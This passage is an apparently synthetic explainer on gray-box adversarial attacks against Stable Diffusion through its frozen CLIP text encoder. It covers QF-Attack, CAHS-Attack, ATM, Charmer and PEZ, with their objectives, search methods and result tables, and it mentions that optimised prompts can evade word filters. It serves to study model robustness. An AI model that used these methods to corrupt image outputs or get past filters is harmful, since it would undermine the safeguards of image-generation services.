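# Gray-box attacks on text-to-image models through a frozen public CLIP text encoder

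## What a text-to-image model does with a prompt, and what a gray-box attacker can see

A text-to-image model produces a picture from a written description, called a prompt. Security researchers have attacked Stable Diffusion more often than any other such model, largely because anyone can download it. It was released in August 2022 by CompVis, a university research group in Munich, which created it with the company Stability AI and the organisation that compiled its training data, LAION. Stable Diffusion relies mainly on two networks. A text encoder turns the prompt into vectors, which are lists of numbers, and a much larger denoising network uses those vectors to guide it as it turns random noise into a picture.

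Stable Diffusion's text encoder comes from CLIP, a pair of networks for text and images that OpenAI published in 2021. The makers of Stable Diffusion kept the encoder frozen, so its weights, the numbers a network learns in training, did not change while they trained the denoising network. An attacker can therefore use a private copy of the encoder to search for a small prompt edit that spoils or redirects the picture. In this kind of gray-box attack, the attacker has the encoder's weights but not the denoising network's, and does not query the denoising network during the search. *A Pilot Study of Query-Free Adversarial Attack against Stable Diffusion* (Zhuang, Zhang and Liu, 2023) showed that adding five characters to the prompt could be enough. Most of the published experiments date from 2023 and 2024 and used versions of Stable Diffusion that newer models have since overtaken.

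### From words to picture

Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion with Diffusers* (2022), a walkthrough from the company that hosts the model's files, shows how the model turns the prompt "a photograph of an astronaut riding a horse" into an image. First, the tokenizer splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Hugging Face's CLIP documentation lists a vocabulary of 49,408 entries and a limit of 77 tokens per text. Each of the prompt's eight words is common enough to be a single token. The tokenizer adds a start-of-text token before them and an end-of-text token after them, then fills the remaining 67 places with padding. If a prompt is too long, the tokenizer cuts off the excess.

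An embedding layer, in effect a lookup table, then replaces each token with a vector of 768 numbers, its token embedding. The embedding for "horse" is the same in every prompt. Context enters only in the text encoder proper, where each layer mixes information between positions. The encoder outputs 77 new vectors of 768 numbers each, the token states, and the state at "horse" also carries some information about the riding and the astronaut. Each position in CLIP's text encoder can draw only on itself and earlier positions, which matters a lot for attacks that add text at the end of the prompt. The state at "astronaut", for example, holds nothing about the horse.

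Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) found in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* that a model can denoise a compressed version of the image, called the latent, with much less computation. For a 512 by 512 pixel image with three colour channels, Stable Diffusion's latent is a block of 4 × 64 × 64 numbers, 48 times fewer than the image contains. Generation starts with a latent of random numbers. The denoising network estimates how much of the latent is noise, a scheduling rule removes part of that noise, and these two steps repeat about 50 times. An image decoder then expands the cleaned latent into pixels.

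The prompt has its say in every round, through an operation called cross-attention. In the notation of Rombach and colleagues, it is

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V .$$

The network computes $Q$ from the half-finished picture, with one row for each location, and computes $K$ and $V$ from the token states, with one row for each token. The product $QK^{T}$ scores every location against every token. Dividing by $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the length of the rows being compared, keeps the scores from getting too large, and the softmax turns each location's scores into weights that add up to 1. Each location then receives a blend of the rows of $V$, mixed according to its weights. A token's weights across all locations form a map over the image. *A-STAR* (2023), a paper on getting several objects into one picture, shows maps for "cat" and "bird" that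 are strong where each animal appears.

To strengthen the prompt's effect, the model runs the network twice in each round, once with the prompt's token states and once with those of an empty text. These runs give the noise estimates $\epsilon_{p}$ and $\epsilon_{0}$, and the model continues with $\epsilon_{0}+7.5\,(\epsilon_{p}-\epsilon_{0})$, which multiplies the difference between them by 7.5 (the default setting, which users can change). The image also depends on the starting noise, so the same prompt gives a different astronaut each time unless the user fixes the seed, the number from which the software generates that noise.

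### How CLIP learned to match texts with pictures

CLIP compares vectors by their cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}.$$

For $a=(3,4)$ and $b=(4,3)$, the numerator is $3\times4+4\times3=24$. Both vectors have length 5, since $\sqrt{9+16}=5$, so the similarity is $24/25=0.96$. Vectors in the same direction score 1, perpendicular vectors score 0, and vectors in opposite directions score −1. Length doesn't affect the score, so replacing $(3,4)$ with $(6,8)$ would still give 0.96.

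*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) describes how OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million images from the internet and their accompanying texts. One of CLIP's two networks turns an image into a vector, and the other turns a text into a vector of the same length. A training batch of three captioned photographs, of a bicycle, a bird and a car, has nine possible image-caption pairings, three right and six wrong. Training raises the cosine similarity of the right pairs and lowers that of the wrong ones. A batch of $N$ pairs has $N$ right pairings and $N^{2}-N$ wrong ones. Real batches are far larger than three, so training compares each caption with many wrong images.

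*Fine-Grained Classification* (2025) names the objective as a symmetric cross-entropy. For image $i$, with $s_{ij}$ its similarity to caption $j$, the penalty is

$$-\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j}e^{s_{ij}/\tau}},$$

where $\tau$ is a scaling number that CLIP also learns. The fraction is the share of the total that the right caption gets, so the penalty approaches zero as that share approaches 1. "Symmetric" means that training applies the same penalty in the other direction, from each caption to all the images.

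Only the ranking of the similarity scores has to be correct, and the scores themselves stay low. Zhuang and colleagues measured an average similarity of 0.277 between ordinary, unaltered prompts and the pictures Stable Diffusion made from them. In this literature's tables, a good match therefore usually scores well below 1.

### Why developers reuse the encoder and freeze it

*Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding* (Saharia, Chan and colleagues, 2022), which introduced Google's image model Imagen, gives the usual reasons for freezing the encoder. Developers can compute the vectors for all their training captions once, in advance, and the encoder then adds almost nothing to the computing time and memory that training takes. NVIDIA's *Stable Diffusion* documentation explains how to do this. Also, because CLIP was trained on captioned pictures, it is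 likely to represent the visual side of words, which an image generator needs, and developers don't have to train it to do so themselves.

Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v1-4 Model Card* credits Imagen for the idea of a "fixed, pretrained text encoder". Stable Diffusion uses a frozen CLIP encoder, while Imagen uses T5-XXL, a much larger language model trained on text alone. Saharia and colleagues found that the two encoders did about equally well on simple captions, but human judges preferred the T5-XXL images on a set of harder prompts.

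The 2021 design of Rombach and colleagues trained the text encoder together with the denoising network instead of freezing it, so no earlier public copy of that encoder existed for an attacker to find. Once a denoising network has learned to work from one encoder's vectors, changing the encoder takes a lot of computation, because the network has to learn the new vectors. *TextCraftor* (2024) puts the training of Stable Diffusion from scratch at 6,250 days on a single A100, a data-centre chip, which agrees with the 150,000 hours on the model card. Stable Diffusion 3.5 still includes the same OpenAI encoder, now alongside two others, according to Hugging Face's list of components.

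### One vector for the text, 77 for the picture

CLIP's text encoder gives two kinds of output, and attack papers do not always keep them apart. The documentation from AdapterHub, a software project for adapting language models, shows both in a few lines of code. The first is the full set of token states. The second is the state at the end-of-text token alone, which has drawn on every word before it and so can stand for the whole text. To compare that state with an image, CLIP multiplies it by one more learned matrix, the projection, which carries it into the space where the image vectors lie. The result is the pooled embedding. (Software packages often give the name "pooled output" to the state before projection, a source of confusion that *How to obtain correct text embeddings from CLIP?*, a thread on a developers' forum, illustrates.)

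Stable Diffusion's denoising network receives the text encoder's "non-pooled output", according to Hugging Face's model card. This means it receives all 77 token states but not the pooled embedding. An attacker who wants to use CLIP to compare a prompt with an image has to use the pooled embedding, because it is the only text vector that can be compared with an image. The attacker's search then minimises a loss, which measures how far the current prompt is from what the attacker wants. That loss is calculated from 768 numbers, while the denoising network receives 77 × 768 = 59,136.

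In principle, a loss computed on the end-of-text state could miss much of what the denoising network receives. Very different sets of token states can share one end-of-text state, and the loss would rate them as equal. Cosine similarity also does not account for a vector's length, which affects the denoising network. An attacker who adds a suffix (extra characters or tokens at the end) is further limited because the encoder works from left to right. Whatever follows "a photograph of an astronaut riding a horse", the states of the start token and those eight words stay the same. The pooled embedding may come to resemble that of a bird, but the denoising network will still receive an unchanged state for "horse".

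The two outputs are still linked, because the end-of-text state, before projection, is one of the 77 vectors that the network receives. The states at the other positions after the edit, including padding, can also change because those positions attend to the added tokens. With this prompt, 68 of the 77 states can change. A search on the pooled embedding therefore changes the generator's input, often substantially, but not necessarily in the intended way.

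*Asymmetric Bias in Text-to-Image Generation with Adversarial Attacks* (Shahgir, Kong and colleagues, 2023) instead compares the token states directly, joined end to end as one long vector. This vector covers everything the generator receives, but it can't be compared directly with images. The comparison also weights all positions equally, whereas cross-attention gives some tokens far more weight than others. *On the Multi-modal Vulnerability of Diffusion Models* (Yang, Bai and colleagues, 2024) describes the generator as if it took a single text vector as input. This keeps the formulas short, but it is a simplification for Stable Diffusion and hides the step where a search on the pooled embedding can go wrong.

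### Why the public encoder is a good surrogate

Attackers who cannot get at a victim model often optimise against a surrogate, a model they do hold, and hope that what works on one will work on the other. Normally the two merely resemble each other. Here the surrogate is a component of the victim. Write $E$ for the tokenizer, embedding layer and text encoder together, $G$ for everything after them, and $z$ for the starting noise. The picture made from a prompt $x$ is then

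$$\text{image}=G(z,\,E(x)).$$

The prompt appears nowhere else in the formula, so two prompts that produced identical token states would produce the same picture with the same seed and settings, however different the prompts looked to a person. Because the developers froze $E$, the attacker's copy computes the same function as the victim's.

Code for running Stable Diffusion shows that training left its text encoder unchanged. Hugging Face's walkthrough assembles the model from parts, loading the tokenizer and text encoder from OpenAI's own CLIP repository and the denoising network from CompVis. *Stable Diffusion Deep Dive*, a notebook on Calvin University's computer science site, does the same. The model works normally with OpenAI's copy of the encoder, which it could not do if training had altered the encoder.

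| Stage | What comes out | Can the gray-box attacker compute it? |
|---|---|---|
| Tokenizer | 77 token numbers | Yes, exactly |
| Embedding layer | 77 × 768 token embeddings | Yes, exactly |
| Text encoder | 77 × 768 token states | Yes, exactly |
| Denoising network, about 50 rounds | 4 × 64 × 64 latent | No |
| Image decoder | 3 × 512 × 512 picture | No |

Testing a candidate prompt on the encoder also takes far less compute than generating a picture from it. The encoder has about 123 million weights, compared with the denoising network's 860 million, and CompVis offers it as a separate 492-megabyte file. A test takes one pass through the encoder, whereas a picture takes about a hundred passes through the denoising network, two in each of 50 rounds. Zhuang and colleagues mention an earlier attack that needed 10,000 queries for every prompt it found; at Stable Diffusion's default settings,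 that many pictures would take about a million passes. An attacker who has the encoder's weights can also calculate which small changes to the token embeddings would lower the loss fastest, instead of guessing.

An experiment on the reverse task, writing captions for pictures, supports this argument. Lapid and Sipper (2023), in *I See Dead People*, attacked a captioning model made of an image encoder and a language model, using only the encoder in their search. They made small changes to 1,000 photographs to move the encoder's output away from the original. With the smallest changes they allowed, the average CLIP score between photograph and caption fell from 0.273 to 0.166. They then submitted altered images to the copy of the model that Hugging Face runs online, without knowing how the company had set it up, and got the same wrong captions as on their own machine. The test shows that an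 attack developed on one component can work on a system the attacker does not run, but because that system used the same model, it does not show whether the attack transfers to different ones.

The match is exact only if the attacker knows which encoder the victim uses and which of its layers supplies the token states. NVIDIA's sample settings use the next-to-last layer, while the Hugging Face code for version 1.4 uses the last. The match also fails if a service rewrites prompts before encoding them or a developer retrains the encoder.

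Even with a perfect copy of the encoder, the attacker can compute $E(x)$ but not $G$. Suppose an edit moves a token state from $(3,4)$ to $(4,3)$, the two vectors from the earlier example, with a similarity of 0.96. If the denoising network responds to the sum of the two numbers, it gets 7 both times and the edit has no effect. If it responds to the first minus the second, its input changes from −1 to 1. The real matrices that produce $K$ and $V$ are also sensitive to some directions and not others, in 768 dimensions, and the attacker does not have them. The attacker therefore cannot tell from the size of a shift in the token states whether the picture will stay the same or change completely. The starting noise adds to the uncertainty, so careful experiments make several pictures from each prompt and count how many show the intended effect.

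### White-box, gray-box, black-box

Security researchers classify attacks by what the attacker can access. A white-box attacker has all the weights of the encoder, the denoising network and the decoder, and can therefore generate images at will and calculate how each token affects the pixels. A black-box attacker has no weights and learns only by submitting prompts and looking at the results. Gray-box access is anything in between, and the term is used inconsistently.

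Zhuang and colleagues call their attack "query-free" and say the attacker cannot see the diffusion model. Lapid and Sipper cite that work and also assume that the attacker knows the encoder but not the rest of the model, but they call their attack "gray-box". Zhang, Wang and Liu (2024), in *Revealing Vulnerabilities in Stable Diffusion via Targeted Attacks*, write "grey-box" and justify the term, much as above, by noting that image models commonly use a frozen CLIP encoder and that an adversary can easily get one. They apply "black-box" only to the denoising network and the decoder. Yang and colleagues describe the same situation as a white-box CLIP model attached to a generator that the attacker can neither inspect nor query.

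Surveys also define these terms differently. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) recognises only white-box and black-box attacks. It classes the query-free attack as white-box, although its own definition of white-box requires full knowledge of the victim. *Responsible Diffusion* (Wei, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) does have a gray-box category, but its attacker has no weights and instead extracts the denoising network's intermediate output at each step. This is close to the opposite of the encoder attack, in which the attacker holds only CLIP and cannot see the denoising network. Two papers that report "gray-box" success rates may therefore be measuring unrelated attacks.

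The gray-box restriction is voluntary for Stable Diffusion, because all of its parts are public and an attacker could download the whole model to get white-box access. Researchers leave the denoising network out of the search to save computing time and to simulate an attack on a company that keeps its image generator private but built it on a public text encoder.

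## Changing a few characters so that the image no longer fits the prompt

The simplest gray-box attack moves the encoder's output for a prompt as far as possible from where it started, in the hope that the picture will move too. It is untargeted, so any departure from the prompt counts as success. Zhuang and colleagues published such an attack in March 2023, and later papers call it QF-Attack, for "query-free". Write $\tau(x)$ for the text encoder's vector for the original prompt $x$, and $x'$ for the edited prompt. The attacker looks for

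$$\min_{x'}\ \cos\big(\tau(x),\tau(x')\big),$$

where $x'$ is the original prompt plus five characters. An unchanged prompt scores 1, and the attacker wants the lowest score that five characters can produce.

The five characters come after the last word, so they don't change the states of the original words and can affect the image only through the positions after those words.

### Three ways to search

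An English keyboard has 95 printable characters, including the space, so there are about 7.7 billion possible five-character suffixes. That is too many to try even on a small encoder, so Zhuang and colleagues compared three search methods that avoid testing every suffix.

A greedy search fills one place at a time with the character that scores best, and does not revise earlier choices. Filling five places from a set of 95 characters would take 475 passes through the encoder. The search can miss five characters that work well together if none of them looks promising alone.

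A genetic search keeps a pool of candidates, makes random changes to them and carries the lowest-scoring ones into the next round. It can recover from a bad early choice, because a later change can replace any character. Zhuang and colleagues ran 1,000 candidates for each prompt, in 50 rounds of 20.

Projected gradient descent makes more use of the encoder's weights. Characters are discrete, with nothing halfway between "k" and "7", so the attacker temporarily lets each position hold a blend of characters. The attacker uses the weights to compute which change to the blend would lower the similarity fastest, takes a small step in that direction, moves the result back to the nearest permitted value (the "projection"), and repeats. At the end, the attacker rounds the blends to real characters, which can undo some of the reduction in similarity.

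To see whether the pictures changed as well, Zhuang and colleagues used Stable Diffusion 1.4 to make ten images from each of 20 prompts. The average CLIP score was 0.277 for the clean prompts. It fell to 0.271 with five random characters added to the end and to 0.203 with five chosen by the genetic search. The second drop is about twelve times the first, which rules out the possibility that any five added characters would have the same effect. The sample is small, though, because all ten images from a prompt share the same edit and the test therefore covers only 20 edits.

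### Removing one object and leaving the rest

An attacker may prefer to remove one object from the picture, such as the bicycle from "a bird and a bicycle". The plain objective is unreliable for this because it rewards movement in every direction, so the attack may remove the bird instead. Zhuang and colleagues therefore restricted the loss to "steerable key dimensions", the parts of the vector that seem to represent the unwanted object.

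To find them, the attacker writes $n$ pairs of sentences that differ only in whether they mention the object. One pair might be "the sun set over the hills and a bicycle" and "the sun set over the hills". Subtracting the second vector of pair $i$ from the first gives a difference $d_i$, with one number for each dimension. A dimension $j$ counts as key if its differences nearly always have the same sign:

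$$I_j=1\ \text{ if }\ \Big|\sum_{i=1}^{n}\text{sign}(d_{ij})\Big|>0.9\,n,\qquad I_j=0\ \text{ otherwise.}$$

Zhuang and colleagues used ten pairs, so a dimension meets the threshold of 0.9 only if all ten differences have the same sign. If nine are positive and one is negative, the signs sum to 8, short of the required 9. A dimension with random signs would pass with a probability of 2 in 1,024, so on average only one or two of the 768 dimensions would pass by chance.

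The attacker then multiplies both vectors by the mask $I$, which sets every other dimension to zero, and minimises the cosine similarity of what remains:

$$\min_{x'}\ \cos\big(\tau(x)\odot I,\ \tau(x')\odot I\big),$$

where $\odot$ means multiplication entry by entry. Take a vector $(3,4,5)$ and the mask $(1,1,0)$. An edit that changes the vector to $(4,3,5)$ lowers the masked similarity to 0.96. An edit that changes it to $(3,4,-5)$ leaves the masked similarity at 1, although the vector now points in a very different direction, and the search has no reason to choose it.

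Zhuang and colleagues report that this attack removed the chosen content from Stable Diffusion's pictures and left most of the rest alone. The formula does not guarantee that the rest will be preserved. It neither rewards nor penalizes changes to the other dimensions, so the bird stays in the picture only if the suffix happens not to remove it. The mask may also include dimensions that are not specific to the bicycle. The sentence with the bicycle is always the longer one, so a dimension that responds to extra words in general would also pass the sign test.

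*Character As Pixels*, presented at the artificial intelligence conference IJCAI in 2023, describes an attack that changes characters in the prompt to alter a property of one subject, for example to turn a brown dog white. The attack treats the image model as a black box, so the attacker does not need the encoder.

### What the attacker saves by not making pictures

The genetic search takes 1,000 passes through the text encoder. By comparison, Maus, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *Black Box Adversarial Prompting for Foundation Models*, judged every candidate prompt by the pictures it produced. They searched for four-token prompts that would make Stable Diffusion 1.5 draw a chosen class of object, generating five pictures per candidate and scoring them with an image classifier. They allowed 5,000 candidates for most tasks and 10,000 for the hardest, in which the four tokens had to override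 a phrase such as "a picture of the ocean".

A full run therefore generates 25,000 to 50,000 pictures. Each picture takes 25 rounds of two passes, so the run makes 1.25 to 2.5 million passes through the much larger denoising network. Runs could stop early if they made no progress, and many probably did, since Maus and colleagues report that a typical run took 30 to 60 minutes on one A100 chip. All their experiments, including some on language models, took about 1,000 hours of chip time.

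This money buys information that the encoder cannot supply. With the words "pegasus yorkshire wwii taken" in front of "a picture of the ocean", the model drew aircraft, although none of the four words produced an aircraft by itself. On the hardest task, the better of two search methods produced the target class in most of its five pictures for 25% of specific classes and 37% of broader ones, while the other method never succeeded. The comparison with QF-Attack is not quite fair, because producing a chosen object is harder than spoiling a picture in any way.

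*Stable Diffusion is Unstable* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) presents ATM, a white-box attack that spoils the picture by changing the prompt's wording. At each of 100 search steps, ATM generates a picture and traces back through the whole image model to calculate which changes of wording would have made the picture less recognisable. It then draws up to 100 candidate prompts and generates a picture from each to see which ones work. This takes about 200 pictures per prompt, far fewer than Maus and colleagues needed, because the attacker can calculate how to change the prompt instead of inferring it from thousands of trials.

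ATM replaces or adds whole words but must keep the noun that names the object. Du and colleagues tested it on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Short prompts had the form "A photo of" plus the class name, and ChatGPT wrote the long ones. An attack succeeded if a CLIP classifier no longer recognised the object. ATM succeeded on 91.1% of short prompts and 81.2% of long ones, compared with 79.2% and 41.4% for random edits.

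Those rates probably overstate every method's success. Du and colleagues give no failure rate for unedited prompts, and CLIP is an unreliable way to judge the images. *Robustness in Both Domains* (Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2025) reports that a CLIP model of the type used in Stable Diffusion labels 76.4% of real ImageNet photographs correctly. Some attacks counted as successful may therefore be classifier errors.

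### CAHS-Attack: editing the words as well as the ending

*CAHS-Attack* (Xia, Dai and colleagues, November 2025) pursues the same objective as QF-Attack with a different search method. It also uses Stable Diffusion 1.4 and its public encoder. The attack first changes three characters inside the prompt, then adds three at the end.

The first stage is a genetic search in which every candidate differs from the original prompt by exactly three characters. Ordinary genetic algorithms also combine pieces of two candidates, a step called crossover, but Xia and colleagues dropped it because it breaks up the sentence. A mutation either puts a new character in one of the three altered places, or restores one of them and alters a different place instead. For example, a mutation could turn "bic)cle" into "bicyc#e" by restoring the "y" and replacing the "l", which keeps the number of altered characters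 the same. The candidates with the lowest similarity to the original prompt go on to the second stage.

That stage uses Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from programs that play board games. Each surviving prompt is the root of a tree, and each branch adds one character to the suffix. The search repeats a cycle:

1. It follows the branches with the lowest average similarity so far until it reaches the end of one.
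2. It adds a new character there and measures the similarity.
3. It fills any remaining places with random characters, several times over, and measures each complete suffix.
4. It passes the results back up the tree and updates the averages along the way.

If a branch has an average of 0.5 from two visits and the next result is 0.2, the new average is $(2\times0.5+0.2)/3=0.4$, and the branch becomes more attractive. Xia and colleagues made one change to the usual procedure, which was to also save the best complete suffix found by random filling. Suppose three fillings of one branch score 0.6, 0.6 and 0.1, while three fillings of another all score 0.4. The second branch has the better average, but the attacker needs only one good prompt, and the best one is the filling that scored 0.1. At the end, the attack takes the lowest-scoring prompt from either stage.

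Xia and colleagues compared CAHS-Attack with the greedy and genetic versions of QF-Attack, with projected gradient descent and with ATM, using the prompts from Du and colleagues. They wrongly describe QF-Attack as "query-based". It sends nothing to the image model during the search and needs the same access as CAHS-Attack. They also present the two gradient methods as upper bounds on what an attack can achieve, although CAHS-Attack scores far better than both.

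Besides text similarity and CLIP score, their table gives the Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID. It compares two sets of images, here the generated pictures and real photographs. A network called Inception turns each image into a list of features, and the average $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of those features describe each set. The distance is

$$\text{FID}=\|\mu_1-\mu_2\|^2+\text{Tr}\big(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\big),$$

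where Tr, the trace, adds up the numbers on a matrix's diagonal. With a single feature, this is the squared difference of the averages plus the squared difference of the standard deviations. For averages of 0 and 3 and standard deviations of 1 and 2, it is $9+1=10$. Zero means that the two sets match in both respects, and a higher number means that the generated pictures look less like the photographs as a group. FID does not look at prompts at all. If every request for a bird produced a car and every request for a car produced a bird, the set would contain the same kinds of pictures as before and FID would hardly change.

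Each row below is based on 50,000 images, 50 per class. A successful attack has low text similarity, a low CLIP score and a high FID.

| Method | Text similarity, short | CLIP score, short | FID, short | Text similarity, long | CLIP score, long | FID, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 1.000 | 0.279 | 18.5 | 1.000 | 0.318 | 18.0 |
| QF-Attack, greedy | 0.721 | 0.276 | 23.9 | 0.818 | 0.313 | 15.8 |
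| QF-Attack, genetic | 0.600 | 0.257 | 31.3 | 0.797 | 0.318 | 16.6 |
| Projected gradient descent | 0.653 | 0.263 | 29.7 | 0.806 | 0.325 | 15.9 |
| ATM | 0.522 | 0.269 | 30.1 | 0.781 | 0.331 | 16.3 |
| CAHS-Attack | 0.185 | 0.149 | 118.9 | 0.328 | 0.253 | 79.3 |

CAHS-Attack leads on every measure. On short prompts it lowered the CLIP score by 0.130, against 0.022 for the genetic version of QF-Attack.

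### Where the advantage comes from

The methods did not have the same edit budget. CAHS-Attack changed or added six characters, while the original QF-Attack adds five and ATM works with whole words. Xia and colleagues do not state what budget they gave the other methods. One extra character is unlikely to explain such a gap, but the position of the edits could. QF-Attack leaves "bicycle" intact and adds text after it, while CAHS-Attack can alter the word itself. In one of Xia and colleagues' examples, "A black bicycle against brick wall" becomes "A black bic)cle against brick wall". The tokenizer then splits the altered word into pieces, and the denoising network no longer receives any state for "bicycle".

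Their ablations, which are tests with parts of the method removed or rearranged, support this explanation.

| Version | Text similarity, short | CLIP score, short | FID, short | Text similarity, long | CLIP score, long | FID, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic stage only | 0.234 | 0.163 | 65.6 | 0.388 | 0.256 | 29.9 |
| Tree search only | 0.622 | 0.259 | 26.7 | 0.799 | 0.323 | 16.0 |
| Tree search inside the prompt, then genetic suffix | 0.269 | 0.181 | 102.1 | 0.355 | 0.285 | 72.3 |
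| Genetic stage, then a fixed suffix such as "###" | 0.212 | 0.160 | 110.8 | 0.367 | 0.257 | 74.4 |
| Full CAHS-Attack | 0.185 | 0.149 | 118.9 | 0.328 | 0.253 | 79.3 |

The genetic stage, with three changes inside the prompt and no suffix, produces 89% of the full attack's drop in CLIP score on short prompts and 95% on long ones. The tree search alone, which can only add characters at the end, does about as well as the genetic version of QF-Attack (0.259 against 0.257 on short prompts). An elaborate suffix search therefore gains little over a simple one, and most of the improvement comes from editing the words.

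Xia and colleagues attribute the result to the tree search finding suffixes suited to each prompt, not to the added length. Their FID figures cast doubt on this. On short prompts, adding three fixed characters after the genetic stage raises FID from 65.6 to 110.8, and using the tree search's suffix instead raises it only to 118.9. The fixed characters therefore account for about 85% of the increase on short prompts, and for 90% on long ones. The tree search contributes more to the drop in text similarity, where it accounts for more than half of the second stage's reduction.

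Breaking a word may also change the prompt's meaning. Three changes are enough to replace every letter of "hen", an ImageNet class, and a model that then fails to draw a hen has not made an error. CAHS-Attack has no rule against such edits. ATM handles this better because it must keep the noun, though the words it adds can also change the prompt's meaning.

Other researchers restrict which edits are allowed. *Evaluating the Robustness of Text-to-image* (2023) allows only errors that people make, such as typing mistakes, look-alike characters and misspellings by sound. In June 2025, Abad Rocamora and colleagues reused the objective of Zhuang and colleagues but capped the Levenshtein distance, the number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into another. They also forbade edits that create a new English word, since changing one letter can turn "car"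 into "cat". The Levenshtein distance between "bic)cle" and "bicycle" is one, while a QF-Attack prompt is five edits from the original and a CAHS-Attack prompt is up to six.

Abad Rocamora and colleagues' search method, Charmer, first tests each possible edit position and then tries every character at the most promising ones. A caption of 40 letters has 40 positions for a replacement and 41 for an insertion. Trying 95 characters at each of the best 20 positions brings the total for one edit to about 2,000 passes through the encoder. They applied the method to Stable Diffusion 1.5 and to SDXL, a larger successor with two CLIP text encoders, where the attacker lowers the average similarity across both. On SDXL, two edits were enough to produce completely different pictures for two of the five captions they show. They scored the pictures with a third CLIP model, which neither generator uses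 and which the attack had not been optimized against.

Such a cap makes results from different papers easier to compare. *RT2I-Bench* is a benchmark with the same purpose, and it rates attacks on text-to-image systems for effectiveness, transfer and stealth.

### Does a larger change in the text mean a larger change in the picture?

Every encoder-only attack depends on lower text similarity making the image fit the prompt less well. On short prompts, the results of Xia and colleagues mostly show this pattern. Text similarity falls from 0.721 (greedy) to 0.653 (projected gradient descent) to 0.600 (genetic), and the CLIP score falls from 0.276 to 0.263 to 0.257. CAHS-Attack has the lowest value on both measures. ATM is the exception. It has the second-lowest text similarity, but its CLIP score of 0.269 is higher than those of two methods that reduced text similarity less.

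On long prompts, a drop in text similarity came with a clear drop in CLIP score only for CAHS-Attack. The other four methods changed the encoder's output, cutting text similarity to about 0.8, but did no visible harm to the images as measured by CLIP score or FID. Their CLIP scores barely fell or even rose. ATM lowered text similarity the most of the four, to 0.781, yet its images matched the prompt better than those from clean prompts, with a CLIP score of 0.331 against 0.318. All four also had a lower FID than the clean prompts, so their images looked slightly more like real photographs.

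The long prompts help explain this because they describe an object in several ways. The prompt for clogs, for example, mentions a thick sole, wood, leather and the Dutch. A suffix does not change the states for any of those words, so the denoising network can still draw the object from them. A drop from 1 to 0.8 in one overall score does not show which parts of the description survived.

However, the reruns behind these figures may have been weaker than the original attacks. On long prompts, Du and colleagues report an FID of 29.65 for ATM and 24.16 even for random edits, while Xia and colleagues report only 16.3 for what should be the same ATM attack on the same prompts. QF-Attack's genetic search also did worse in the new test, where it lowered the CLIP score on short prompts by 0.022, compared with the 0.074 that Zhuang and colleagues measured on a different set of prompts. Faulty reruns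 could explain why the pictures stayed so good, but not why the text similarity still fell, and in ATM's case fell further than in the original paper.

The original ATM experiments show the same mismatch. On long prompts, Du and colleagues found that random edits left text similarity at 0.94 and succeeded 41.4% of the time, while ATM with 50 search steps left it at 0.97 and succeeded 68.7% of the time. Going from 100 steps to 150 lowered similarity from 0.84 to 0.82, but the success rate also fell, from 81.2% to 67.2%. Removing the rules that keep the wording fluent and close to the original lowered similarity to 0.37 and raised success only to 91.3%. ATM can do a lot of damage with a small change because its search uses the generated images, which lets it find the few directions that strongly affect the denoising network.

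In the CAHS-Attack ablations on long prompts, the version with its stages swapped had a lower text similarity than the genetic stage alone (0.355 against 0.388), but its images matched the prompt better (0.285 against 0.256). In these experiments, the images always changed clearly when text similarity fell below about 0.4, but similarity between 0.5 and 1 was a poor guide to how much they changed.

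Xia and colleagues conclude that Stable Diffusion's fragility stems from its CLIP text encoder, but an experiment by Du and colleagues suggests that the encoder is only part of the cause. They had noticed that a mountain vanished from the picture when the prompt also included the word "peafowl". To prevent the words from affecting each other inside the encoder, they encoded a prompt about a mountain and a prompt about a peafowl separately, then joined the two sets of states and gave them to the denoising network. Almost nothing of the mountain appeared, even though the peafowl prompt could not have changed the mountain's states. The conflict must therefore have arisen in the denoising network.

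Du and colleagues propose that the two objects compete for space as the picture forms, and that the one whose outline appears sooner wins. They made pictures of 1,000 classes from the same starting noise and measured at each of 50 steps how closely the unfinished picture resembled the final one. Some classes took shape much earlier than others. They also started with the prompt "a photo of a silver salmon" and switched to "a photo of a feather" after the first few steps. The model finished with a feather in the outline of the salmon. When they switched to "a photo of a magician", no magician appeared. The feather appeared because its outline is similar to the salmon's, and an attacker who has only the text encoder cannot measure that similarity.

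## Recovering a prompt that reproduces a given image

An untargeted attack only has to move a prompt's vector away from its starting point, but an attacker who wants a particular picture needs a target vector. CLIP can supply one by encoding an image that shows what the attacker wants. *Hard Prompts Made Easy* (Wen, Jain and colleagues, 2023) used this to build PEZ, which takes a picture and searches for a short prompt that will make an image generator draw something similar. This task is known as prompt recovery or prompt inversion. The paper appeared in February 2023, a month before QF-Attack.

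PEZ was a tool for people who have an image in mind but don't know how to describe it. But it needs only the access available in a gray-box attack, and later targeted attacks use a very similar search. Wen and colleagues, who developed PEZ, warned that optimised prompts can get past filters that only look for banned words.

For a target image $x$, PEZ minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(P)=1-\cos\big(f(P),\,g(x)\big),$$

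where $f(P)$ is the pooled embedding of the prompt $P$ and $g(x)$ is CLIP's vector for the image. A similarity of 0.3 gives a loss of 0.7. Since even well-matched texts and images score only about 0.28, the loss never gets near zero.

The target can also be text. Wen and colleagues replaced $g(x)$ with the vector of a long prompt and searched for a shorter prompt with the same meaning. Three or four tokens were sometimes enough to produce very similar pictures.

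### Why gradients cannot change words directly

The attacker can use a gradient to estimate how the loss would respond to a tiny change in each number of a token embedding. But a small step away from the embedding of "car" produces a vector that doesn't correspond to any word. The attacker also can't try every combination of tokens, because there are more than $10^{37}$ sequences of eight tokens.

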